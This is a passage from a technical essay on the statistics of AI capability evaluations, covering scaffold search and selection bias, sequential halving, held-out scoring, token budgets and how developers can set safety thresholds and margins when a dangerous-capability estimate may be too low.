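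For example, suppose an event can happen in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The changed model produces the first way in half of its runs and the second in one run in 10,000. With 100 runs per evaluation, the second way would not occur in about 99% of evaluations, and these would estimate the event's total probability at about one in a million, half the true value. In the other 1%, the second way would occur once, and its large weight would raise the estimate to about 101 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, but almost every evaluation gives a value that is too low.

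Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) put an upper limit on the success rate instead of estimating it. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, they reanalysed a four-milestone task from the original study, on which two Gemini models had failed all ten runs at every milestone. They asked how many tries at individual milestones an agent could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

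If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 tries, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is 10, because any four successes among its tries are enough. The same 40 failures therefore support very different claims depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent would do no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, and that it can't find another route. Similar assumptions failed in the earlier experiments.

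### Differences between teams

An evaluation team's skills and habits influence which configurations it picks, so its ten scaffolds may resemble each other more than they resemble another team's.

Suppose true averages are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points between teams and also 5 points between one team's configurations. If a team tries ten configurations, the variance of its best is 25 + 0.34 × 25, or about 34. With 100 configurations it is about 30, and it can't fall below 25, because all the team's configurations share its strengths and weaknesses. Ten independent teams trying one configuration each are more useful here, because the variance of the overall best is only about 17 and its expected value is 10.9 points above the overall average, compared with 7.7 for one team trying ten.

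For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. In the first, seven agents solved between 14 and 19 of 20 challenges. In the second, four agents solved 20, 5, 3 and 2 of 62.

The three weakest agents in the second competition all came from Palisade, which ran the experiment. About two-thirds of the challenges required agents to contact external machines, and Palisade hadn't designed its software to do that. Three more agents with the same limitation would probably have added little.

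The results don't isolate the effect of the team, since the agents didn't all use the same model. Performance also varied within a team. In the first competition, Palisade's two agents solved 19 and 14 challenges, which was the full range of the results. Of the other agents that solved 19, one took about 500 hours to develop and another took 17, so development time was a poor guide to performance, at least on challenges that were nearly too easy to separate the best agents.

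Two results for the same model give clearer evidence. Petrov and Volkov report that one team measured a success rate of up to 40% for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, and another team reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation. Rerunning the first team's setup would have revealed almost none of this difference.

Small experiments can exaggerate such differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds and found that changing only the scaffold moved a model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it tested each combination on only 15 tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks with a 50% success rate, the highest and lowest scores among four equally good scaffolds with independent errors would differ by about that much through luck alone. Using the same tasks for every scaffold would reduce the effect of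 luck, but 15 tasks are still too few to show how large the true difference is.

Teams that start from a shared setup may differ much less. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, public bodies from Britain, the EU and Australia tested two models on hacking tasks, starting from a common baseline and then varying the settings. Removing one tool or changing one prompt had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. The exercise had little statistical power, and it didn't include the kind of redesign that raised GPT-4o's score.

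More tasks can't remove the uncertainty from having tried too few scaffolds. When an evaluator ranks models by averaging their results over several tasks and scaffolds, the variance of the error is

A/(number of tasks) + B/(number of scaffolds) + E/(tasks × scaffolds),

where A and B measure how much the models' relative performance depends on the task and the scaffold, and E covers the remaining variation. Adding tasks leaves the middle term unchanged. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated these terms for nine benchmarks, using a reliability measure on which 1 means the ranking contains no error. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the latter by at most about 0.10.

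### Which efforts raise the variance

Repeated runs reliably lower the variance if the evaluator averages them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reran one unchanged evaluation of 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria every time. The average of four such runs would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but averaging would not correct for criteria that were consistently too strict.

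Larger token budgets can increase or decrease the variance. If a larger budget raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, the standard error for 100 independent tasks rises from 4 to 5 points. If it raises the rate from 50% to 80%, the standard error falls from 5 to 4 points. These one-point changes are small compared with the 30-point gains in score.

| Extra effort | Effect on variance |
|---|---|
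| Repeated runs, averaged | Lowers the part that comes from luck in the runs |
| Repeated runs, recording whether any succeeded | Raises it until pass@k reaches 50%, then lowers it |
| New configurations, reporting the highest score | Usually lowers it, but can raise it while good configurations are rare finds |
| New configurations, with a held-out score | Raises it if tuning leaves fewer tasks for the final score |
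| Larger token budget | Raises it as the success rate approaches 50%, lowers it beyond that |
| More independent teams, averaged | Lowers the part that comes from differences between teams |

The claimed trade-off therefore holds in some cases but not all. The best reason to avoid trying new configurations is selection bias, and an evaluator who can collect more tasks for a held-out set can remove that bias without making the final score noisier.

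## How many attempts to run

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between trying more configurations and measuring each one more precisely. Suppose the bug-fixing team can afford 2,000 runs. With five configurations, it can measure each one precisely but may never try a good one. With 100, it will almost certainly try some good ones but may not be able to tell which they are.

### Sharing 2,000 runs

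Suppose the true averages of the configurations the team might build follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The team splits its 2,000 runs equally among M configurations, so each gets n = 2,000/M runs. Every run uses a new task, and the team picks the configuration with the highest score.

The variance of a single pass-or-fail run is about 0.25, or 2,500 in squared percentage points, so luck adds 2,500/n to the variance of each score. Real differences between configurations add 25. The share of the variance that comes from real differences is

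r = 25/(25 + 2,500/n).

If a configuration scores x, the best guess of its true average is 50 + r(x − 50), because some of any unusually high score is luck. The highest of M scores is on average e standard deviations above the mean, where e is the "expected highest error" from the earlier table, such as 1.87 for 20 configurations. Hence

winner's expected observed score = 50 + e√(25 + 2,500/n),

winner's expected true average = 50 + r × e√(25 + 2,500/n).

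| Configurations, M | Runs of each, n | r | Best true average among them | Winner's observed score | Winner's true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.80 | 55.8% | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.67 | 57.7% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.50 | 59.3% | 63.2% | 56.6% |
| 40 | 50 | 0.33 | 60.8% | 68.7% | 56.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.17 | 62.5% | 80.7% | 55.1% |

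The winner's true average peaks at about 19 or 20 configurations. Going from 20 to 100 raises e by about a third, but each configuration then gets only 20 runs, so luck mostly determines which one wins. The observed score still keeps rising, so a team that judged its search by the highest score would think 100 configurations had worked far better than 20, when the result was slightly worse.

The team also doesn't need to know the ideal number of attempts precisely, because any number from 10 to 40 gives a result less than 0.4 points below the peak.

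### What moves the peak

With more runs, the team should both try more configurations and test each one more thoroughly.

| Total runs | Best number of configurations | Runs of each | Winner's true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 50 | 54.4% |
| 2,000 | 19 | 105 | 56.6% |
| 8,000 | 45 | 178 | 58.8% |

Each fourfold increase in the budget adds only about 2.2 points. Plant breeders face the same choice when they decide whether to use a field for more varieties or more plots of each. *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments* (1996) likewise reports that the value of a crop trial rises only logarithmically, even with the best number of plots per variety.

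When configurations differ more widely, the best number to try goes up, as it does with a larger budget. Doubling the standard deviation from 5 to 10 points has the same effect as quadrupling the runs, and raises the best number to about 45. Halving it to 2.5 points lowers the best number to about 10. If a few configurations are much better than the rest, the team should try more than the bell curve suggests. In the earlier example, where 5% of configurations averaged 70% and the rest 50%, trying 40 configurations would work better than trying 20, because 50 runs are often enough to reveal a 20-point advantage.

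Shared tasks also help. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, give the variance of the difference between two configurations' scores on the same k tasks as

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)/k,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of single results and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is positive if both configurations tend to pass the same tasks. With separate tasks, the covariance term disappears. For two configurations that average 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points with separate tasks. It falls to 5 points with shared tasks if the covariance is half the variance. In the 2,000-run example, this would raise the winner's true average from 56.6% to 57.6% with 20 configurations, and the best number would be about 30.

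Breeders call r the heritability, h². Their standard equation for the gain from choosing the winner is R = h²iσ, where i is e and σ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. *Hybrid breeding of rice via genomic selection* puts the heritability of rice yield at about 0.16, almost the same as r with 100 configurations. The projected gains are still large because breeders can predict the yields of millions of possible hybrids from their genes without planting them. An evaluator can't do the equivalent if every new configuration leaves fewer runs for the others.

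A rule of thumb from *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* is to aim for a heritability of 0.75. Here that would take 300 runs per configuration, so the budget would cover only six or seven. The winner would average nearly a point less than with 20. But the rule assumes a fixed list of varieties, so it suits an evaluator who has to compare a fixed set of scaffolds.

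### Paying for a held-out score

The winner of 20 has an observed score of 63.2% and a true average of 56.6%, so the team needs a separate score before it can report anything. For a 95% interval of w points on each side, the number of runs on new tasks is about

0.25 × (196/w)².

Estimating the success rate on held-out runs takes 96 runs for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, 384 for 5 points and about 1,070 for 3 points. These numbers don't depend on how many configurations the team tried. If the held-out runs have to come from the same 2,000-run budget, the search gets slightly worse because it has fewer runs.

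| Held-out runs | Best number of configurations | Winner's true average | Standard error of the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 56.6% | No held-out score |
| 400 | 17 | 56.2% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 13 | 55.5% | 1.6 points |

Holding out 400 runs lowers the winner's expected true average by only 0.4 points, which is worth accepting for an unbiased estimate of it. Holding out more makes the score more precise but the choice of configuration worse. Cross-validation has the same trade-off. The usual ten-part version chooses on nine parts and scores on one. Van Hasselt also analysed the reverse, choosing on one part and scoring on nine, which has lower variance but underestimates the best configuration by more.

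The team could instead correct the winning score with the formula. With r = 0.5, half of the 13.2-point advantage is real, which gives 56.6% without any extra runs. But the team would have to estimate r from the variance of its own 20 scores. That variance should be about 50, and the team's estimate of it would have a standard error of about 16. If the estimate is off by one standard error, the corrected score could be as low as 53.5% or as high as 58%, even if the bell curve is exactly right.

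### When to stop trying configurations

Many teams build configurations one at a time and have to decide whether to build another. Suppose for now that they can measure each true average exactly, and that the configurations are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the team tries them says nothing about their quality. After n configurations, the next one sets a record with probability

1/(n + 1),

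because each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best. This holds for any distribution without ties. The chance is 5% after 19 configurations and 1% after 99.

A series of failures to beat the best configuration so far is weak evidence that nothing better exists. The chance that none of the next m configurations beats the best of the first n is n/(n + m). If a team has tried ten configurations, there is therefore a 50% chance that none of the next ten will beat the best of the first ten.

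The expected gain from another configuration is the chance that it beats the previous best multiplied by the average improvement when it does. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a second configuration adds 2.8 points on average, an 11th adds 0.24 and a 21st adds 0.11. The 21st rarely beats the previous best, but when it does, the improvement averages about 2.3 points.

A team should stop when the expected gain from the next configuration is worth less than the configuration costs. Suppose each extra point is worth $1,000 to the team, and building and testing a configuration costs $200. If the team has to fix the number of configurations in advance, it should choose 12, since the 12th is worth $214 on average and the 13th only $194.

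A team that sees each result before deciding can do better. If its best configuration so far averages b, let z = (b − 50)/5. The expected gain from one more is

5 × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. The gain is 0.2 points, worth exactly $200, when b is 56.8%. The team should therefore stop as soon as it finds a configuration that averages at least 56.8%, whether that is the second or the 30th.

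That rule requires the team to know the bell curve in advance. The unbiased estimator analysed by Dodge and colleagues provides a rough check without this assumption. Leave out each of the M configurations in turn and note the highest remaining score. The highest score changes only when the winner is missing, so one configuration was worth on average

(highest score − second-highest score)/M.

If the best two of 20 configurations scored 63% and 60%, the 20th added about 0.15 points to the best score on average. The next one will usually add slightly less. Measurement noise lowers the real gain further, since with 100 runs per configuration, only half of an observed gain is real on average.

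In practice, configurations are rarely exchangeable. People tend to try their most promising ideas first, which makes a new record after n attempts less likely than 1/(n + 1), but they also learn from failures, which makes a new record more likely. Luo and colleagues had a language model propose 80 scaffolds in sequence, using earlier scores as feedback, and found that most of the improvement came early. Exchangeability fails completely when a major new scaffold becomes public, so such a release is a good reason to resume a search.

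### Dropping weak configurations early

Giving every configuration the same number of runs wastes many of them on configurations that are clearly poor. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, which avoids much of this waste by dividing the budget equally among several rounds and dropping the worse half of the configurations after each one. With M configurations, the number of rounds is log₂ M, rounded up, so 16 configurations and 2,000 runs give four rounds of about 500 runs each.

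| Round | Configurations left | New runs of each | Total runs of each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 8 | 62 | 93 |
| 3 | 4 | 125 | 218 |
| 4 | 2 | 250 | 468 |

The two finalists get 468 runs each, compared with 125 if all configurations get the same number. With 16 configurations and equal shares, the winner's true average is 56.6%. Always choosing the best configuration would give 58.8%, so better allocation can add at most 2.2 points.

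The main risk of sequential halving is eliminating a good configuration by bad luck. A score from 31 runs has a standard error of 9 points, so the best of the 16 configurations has roughly a one-in-six chance of finishing in the bottom half in the first round. The method also needs at least M log₂ M runs to try each of M configurations once in the first round, which is 64 runs for 16 configurations and about 10,000 for 1,000. *Box Thirding* (2026) proposes an alternative for budgets too small for the number of configurations.

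Evaluators usually run many agents at once, which could force them to choose which configurations to keep before all the results are in. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii, 2024) proves that running in batches need not change the final choice. Its version of sequential halving finishes all of one configuration's runs for a round before starting the next configuration. With 32 configurations, 20 batches of 5,000 runs lead to the same choice as 100,000 runs one after another.

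Several recent systems use related methods to choose scaffolds and prompts. Luo and colleagues began their final selection with results for every scaffold on at least 30 tasks. They then extended the best 30 scaffolds to 60 tasks, the best 15 to 120 and the best eight to all 300, reusing every earlier result. Finally, they scored the winner on about 300 separate tasks.

Luo and colleagues tested the whole method, including a search that uses fewer runs, on four question-answering and instruction-following benchmarks with two search programs. The scaffolds it selected averaged 70.8% with one program and 72.3% with the other, compared with 69.7% and 70.9% for those selected by testing every scaffold on every task. The method used about half as many runs. Each setting had only three repetitions, with standard deviations of up to 8.5 points, so the small advantage may be luck, but there is little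 sign that halving the runs made the results worse. With one of the programs, the method used 52% of the runs but 65% of the tokens. Better scaffolds tended to use more tokens per task, and the method concentrates its runs on them.

The same experiments also show the value of choosing tasks carefully. When two scaffolds' full scores differed by at most 3 points, testing each on its own random set of 60 tasks ranked them correctly 63% of the time. Testing both on the same random tasks raised this to 65%. Testing both on a shared set of tasks that were chosen because some earlier scaffolds had passed them and others had failed raised it to 73%.

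Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*, raced 12 candidate scaffolds against each other on a pool of 160 tasks. With 40% of the runs needed for a full evaluation, the race selected a scaffold that scored 65.3%, while the best candidate scored 65.7%. Racing did better than dividing the runs equally among the scaffolds at every budget they tried, but they tested only one set of candidates and three task orders. The original scaffold stays in every round, and the system replaces it only if a new one scores higher on the same tasks.

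The advantage of adaptive methods over splitting runs equally can be much larger when good candidates are rare. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) searched 100 prompts for the one that gave the best answers within a length limit. With enough runs, adaptive methods achieved more than 80% or 90% of the best prompt's value, depending on the method, while an equal split achieved 20% to 50%. The equal split rarely found a good prompt that met the limit.

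Evaluators can also reallocate runs after every batch instead of in a few rounds. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) does this to find the best of several models. It adds a bonus to each model's estimated score and gives the next batch to the model with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a model's results accumulate, so a model with few results can still be chosen.

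None of these methods removes selection bias, because a finalist gets through several rounds partly by luck, so the final score still has to come from held-out tasks.

### Forecasting many runs from a few

Adaptive allocation can also divide the runs of a single configuration among tasks. Suppose the estimate for task i has variance vᵢ/nᵢ after nᵢ runs. For a fixed total number of runs, the average over all tasks is most precise if each task gets runs in proportion to √vᵢ. For an ordinary success rate p, vᵢ is p(1 − p), so a task with a 50% success rate should get about 3.6 times as many runs as one with a 2% success rate.

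For pass@k, the approximate variance from the previous section gives a very different answer, which Kazdan and colleagues also prove:

nᵢ proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

For a given number of runs, the uncertainty in a task's estimated pass@k is largest when p, the model's chance of solving the task in one run, is 1/(2k). To estimate pass@100, an evaluator should therefore concentrate runs on tasks that the model solves about once in 200 runs. Tasks it solves a quarter of the time need almost no runs, since it's nearly certain to solve them within 100 attempts.

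The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues always give the next run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the task with the fewest runs. They then fit the beta distribution described earlier, which can handle different numbers of runs per task. To estimate how often a model misbehaves across a set of prompts, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) similarly chooses the prompt whose next result should most reduce uncertainty about the model's overall behaviour.

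Extrapolating a smooth curve can greatly overestimate success rates if a few tasks are much harder than the rest. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 90 tasks in one run, and a 0.01% chance of solving each of ten others. The overall failure rate is 73% after one run and 12.5% after ten. If the failure rate continued to fall by the same factor with every tenfold increase in runs, pass@1,000 would be 99.6%. The true figure is 91%, because most of the ten hard tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 runs. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues found that one common extrapolation often predicted success rates above 100%.

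Their rule did much better than dividing runs equally among tasks in a simulation with one very hard task and many easier ones. On real benchmarks, they couldn't clearly separate the rule's benefit from the beta distribution's. Their checks used 10,000 runs per task, so the results provide no evidence about success rates far below one in 10,000. Such a forecast is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay for thousands of extra runs, but it is weak evidence that a rare success won't happen.

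### More submissions, separate runs or one long run

Runs of a single configuration can also allow different numbers of answers. In the AI Security Institute's study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the models gained from submitting more than one answer per run, with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, in points | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain, with feedback |
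|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 3 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 4 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 14 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 12 | 13 |

The models made 90% of their gain within 3 to 14 submissions, so the limit of 999 was far higher than necessary. But these counts may be low partly because runs ended after about three equivalent answers in a row. When models received no feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

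Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Much of the gain with feedback probably comes from the model guessing until it gets the right answer. On TerminalBench, feedback reduced the number of submissions needed from 14 to 5. A real user could often give this feedback by checking whether the program works.

McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether it is better to use a fixed number of tokens on one long run or split them evenly across ten separate runs. They counted the ten runs as a success if any one succeeded.

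| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks at the largest budgets, but the advantage was large only on the two benchmarks that the models answered without tools. Those questions need few tokens, so a tenth of the budget is enough. On the other three benchmarks, each run needs time to explore files or test code, and splitting a smaller budget ten ways would leave most runs unfinished.

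Newer models gained less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. With only 12 problems, those differences could be luck, but newer models also gained less from separate runs on the other benchmarks.

The results in both columns depend on someone being able to recognise a good answer. That is least realistic for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where separate runs helped most.

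### Is the curve still rising?

Under the AI Security Institute's test, described earlier, a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling of the token budget added at least 0.3 points, equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase.

A model's performance can level off for opposite reasons as its token budget grows. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the older model had reached the limit of its ability, while the newer one had already completed most of the attack.

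With few runs, the test can't distinguish a flat curve from a rising one. If none of 100 independent runs succeeds in the second half of its budget, the true gain from the last doubling could still be about 3 points, a slope of 10, by the formula for repeated failures. An evaluator would need about 1,000 runs without a late success to rule out a slope of 1. A threshold of 1 is therefore useful for a large study, but an evaluator with 100 runs should report the range of slopes consistent with the data.

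### Numbers for the bug-fixing team

The team should decide on the token budget first, because the best scaffold at 1 million tokens may not be the best at 20 million. If its software can save unfinished runs, the team can continue them instead of starting again. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 runs hit the limit, so continuing them to 2 million tokens takes at most 20 million more. Running all 100 again with the higher limit could take 200 million. Continuing runs in this way assumes that the agent doesn't work differently when it knows its limit. The team can keep doubling the limit until the last doubling improves the results too little to justify the extra tokens, or until the budget exceeds what the relevant user could afford. Once the curve is nearly flat, separate runs are a better use of the tokens if the user can recognise a success.

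With a budget of 2,000 runs, a team can reasonably try 10 to 40 new configurations if their true averages have a standard deviation of about 5 points and building them costs nothing. If building each one costs as much as 100 runs, the best number falls to eight, with 150 runs each. If a serious scaffold takes weeks of engineering, the team may be able to build only two or three, and should also look for changes to the prompt or tools that take less work. In every case, it should compare configurations on the same tasks, drop the weak ones early and keep about 400 new tasks for the final score.

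Repeated runs are most useful when the team has run out of tasks. Suppose that half the variance in a score of 50% comes from differences between tasks and half from luck in the runs. One run on each of 400 tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while four runs on each of 100 tasks give 4.0. Even unlimited runs on those 100 tasks would only reduce the error to 3.5, so there is little reason to go beyond four if the claim is about tasks of this kind in general. If the claim is only about those 100 tasks, four runs on each reduce the standard error to 1.8 points and ten reduce it to 1.1.

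## Making decisions from an estimate that may be low

A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs an accurate score. The developer also needs to consider how the consequences of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model differ from those of holding back a safe one.

Suppose a developer tests how often a model can break into simulated company networks. The developer has decided that the model needs stronger safeguards if a skilled criminal could get it to succeed at least 65% of the time. The model succeeds on 50% of the tasks, and there are so many tasks that luck hardly affects the score. But a criminal might find a better scaffold, so the developer considers every true maximum success rate from 50% to 70% equally likely.

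### Why mean squared error is the wrong criterion

Suppose there are three hypothetical methods of estimating the maximum. The first is always 10 points too low, the second is always 10 points too high, and the third is 10 points too low half the time and 10 points too high the other half. All three have a mean squared error of 100. But if each point of underestimation causes a loss of nine units and each point of overestimation causes a loss of one, their average losses are 90, 10 and 50 units.

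Mean squared error also counts errors that can't affect the decision. If the true maximum is 30% and the estimate is 10%, the squared error is 400, but both figures are far below 65%, so the developer makes the right choice. If the true maximum is 66% and the estimate is 64%, the squared error is only 4, but the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards.

### The 90th percentile

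With these costs, the best single figure is the 90th percentile of what the developer believes. To see why, let a be the figure the developer uses and T the true maximum, and raise a by one small step. If T is above a, the step saves nine units per point. If T is below a, it costs one unit per point. Raising a is therefore worthwhile as long as

9 × P(T > a) > P(T < a).

The two sides are equal when there is a 10% chance that T is above a, which in the example happens when a is 68%. The expected loss is 9 units at 68%, compared with 25 units at the mean of 60%.

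More generally, the best percentile is the cost per point of underestimating divided by the sum of the two costs.

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Best percentile | Best figure in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10th | 52% |
| Equal | 50th | 60% |
| 3 times | 75th | 65% |
| 9 times | 90th | 68% |
| 99 times | 99th | 69.8% |

The same rule applies when the decision is yes or no. Let p be the chance that the model is above the danger threshold. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict the model when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10%. Here p is 25%, so the model needs the safeguards even though the developer's average estimate is 5 points below the threshold.

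A published confidence interval doesn't provide this percentile. With 2,000 tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 48% to 52%, and that range leaves out any gain from a better scaffold. The developer has to judge how large that gain could be, using evidence such as positive controls and the improvements other teams have achieved.

When the cost ratio is very high, the answer depends on the possibilities evaluators know least about. Suppose the developer also sees a 5% chance that the scaffold has a serious fault and that the true maximum is 95%. The 90th percentile rises only from 68% to 69%, but the 99th percentile rises from 69.8% to 95%.

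### When false alarms cost more

A false alarm can also do more harm than a missed danger. For example, a model that can break into networks can help companies find weaknesses in their own systems. If criminals already have an equally capable model, restricting the new one may prevent little harm while delaying its use by defenders. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a missed danger, the developer should restrict the model only when p is above 90%. With p at 25%, it should release the model without the extra safeguards.

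A business deciding whether a model can process invoices without supervision may lose more from overestimating the model than from underestimating it. If so, it should plan with a low percentile of the capability estimate, even if a safety team with the same score should use a high one.

No experiment can determine how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and the people who choose this ratio may have an interest in the result. A developer loses revenue from a false alarm, but other people bear much of the harm from a missed danger, so the developer will tend to choose a lower ratio than the public would. Stating the ratio before testing would at least make it harder to choose one that justifies a release already planned.

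### METR's example protocol

A safety margin is a simple way to allow for a score that may be too low. The developer either adds to the score or sets the threshold below the level it considers dangerous. METR showed how this could work in its 2024 example protocol, a companion to its elicitation guidelines. The protocol covers AI systems that could carry out harmful tasks on their own, and METR designed it for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars.

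The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a total L. The time horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L/60.

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at levels 0 to 4 and fails all longer tasks. This gives an L of 3.34 and an H of 1.7 hours.

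Before comparing H with a threshold, the developer adds a margin for possible gains from better elicitation or further training. If better elicitation would raise success by 20 percentage points at both level 3 and level 4, L would rise by 0.4 and the horizon would grow from 1.7 to 3.0 hours. Each half-level gain doubles the horizon, so a modest elicitation gap can require a large margin in hours.

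The adjustment depends on what the developer wants to do. If it plans to publish the model's weights, it has to allow for any fine-tuning that other people might do. If it plans to train a larger version, it has to consider whether that version would be safe to possess.

METR put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that the score is below a threshold, but the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer can run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer that keeps adding runs has to correct for checking several times, because each check is another chance for the interval to fall below the threshold by luck. More runs also don't correct an underestimate caused by a weak scaffold.

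METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one "very conservative" limit. If a model's measured horizon was below one hour, the actions METR considered, including training with up to four times as much effective compute, were unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That limit is of little use for leading models now. Even METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. METR calculated that horizon differently, but the change in method is unlikely to bring it below one hour.

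### Thresholds that trigger more tests

METR recommended setting a very conservative threshold for this evaluation, but it didn't want every alarm to lead to burdensome restrictions. Often the right response would be to pause and build a better evaluation. False alarms would then do less harm, which justifies a lower threshold.

Suppose missing a dangerous model costs 90 units, restricting a safe one costs 10, and another round of testing costs 1. If the new tests always give the right answer, the expected costs are

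release without safeguards: 90p,

restrict: 10(1 − p),

test further: 1.

Further testing has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 1% and 90%. Without the option to test further, the developer would release the model whenever p was below 10%. The early-warning threshold can therefore be set much lower than the threshold for restricting a model.

Real tests are less reliable, but running them first can still be the best choice. If the new tests miss a dangerous model one time in five and never raise a false alarm, testing first has an expected loss of 5.5 units at p = 25%, compared with 7.5 for restricting the model immediately and 22.5 for releasing it.

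The weakness of this approach is that the developer can write another test after failing the first. METR warned that developers under pressure could design the new evaluation to give the result they want, and recommended scrutiny by independent experts. A developer could also specify in advance which further tests it will run and what result would clear the model.

### What companies can rule out

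*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a capability assessment as a set of evaluations followed by analysis of the results. The decision therefore involves judgement as well as comparing a score with a threshold. The report covers emerging practice across the industry, so it can't show what margin any particular company uses.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI warned in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. It adds that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations are "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks".

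The word "conservatively" can be confusing here. Scientists are being conservative when they wait for strong evidence before claiming an effect. But if the effect is a dangerous capability, waiting means treating the model as safe in the meantime. A developer reverses this default if it says it can't rule out the capability and then acts as if the model has it.

### Delay in detecting a crossed threshold

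Capabilities grow between tests, so an underestimate can also delay a warning. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It places dangers on a single scale, from mild to severe, and takes the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. This estimate is a lower bound because an AI model never passes a test above its true level.

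Let y be the true level and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The chance that the tests detect nothing above some lower level x is

exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from x to y. High sensitivity anywhere in that range makes it less likely that the tests miss everything above x.

Suppose a model is dangerous at level 6 and above, and capabilities rise by one level every six months. If r is 1 at every level, the chance of having detected the danger reaches 50% when the true level is 6.7, about four months after the model crossed the threshold. If r is 0.25 at every level, the chance doesn't reach 50% until level 8.8, about 17 months after the model crossed it.

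The bias can also grow over time if evaluators have good tests for mild dangers but poor ones for severe dangers, because a model can improve into the range where the same tests are weak. For example, if r = 1 up to level 5 and r = 0.25 above it, the estimate is on average 1.0 level too low when the true level is 5, 1.7 too low when it is 6, and 2.6 too low when it is 8.

The formula also shows that a safety margin can compensate for moderately weak tests but not for very weak ones. With r = 1, an alarm set at level 3 has a 95% chance of going off by the time the model reaches level 6, a margin of three levels. With r = 0.25, the same chance would require a margin of 12 levels, which is impossible if the scale starts at zero, because the alarm would have to be set at level −6.

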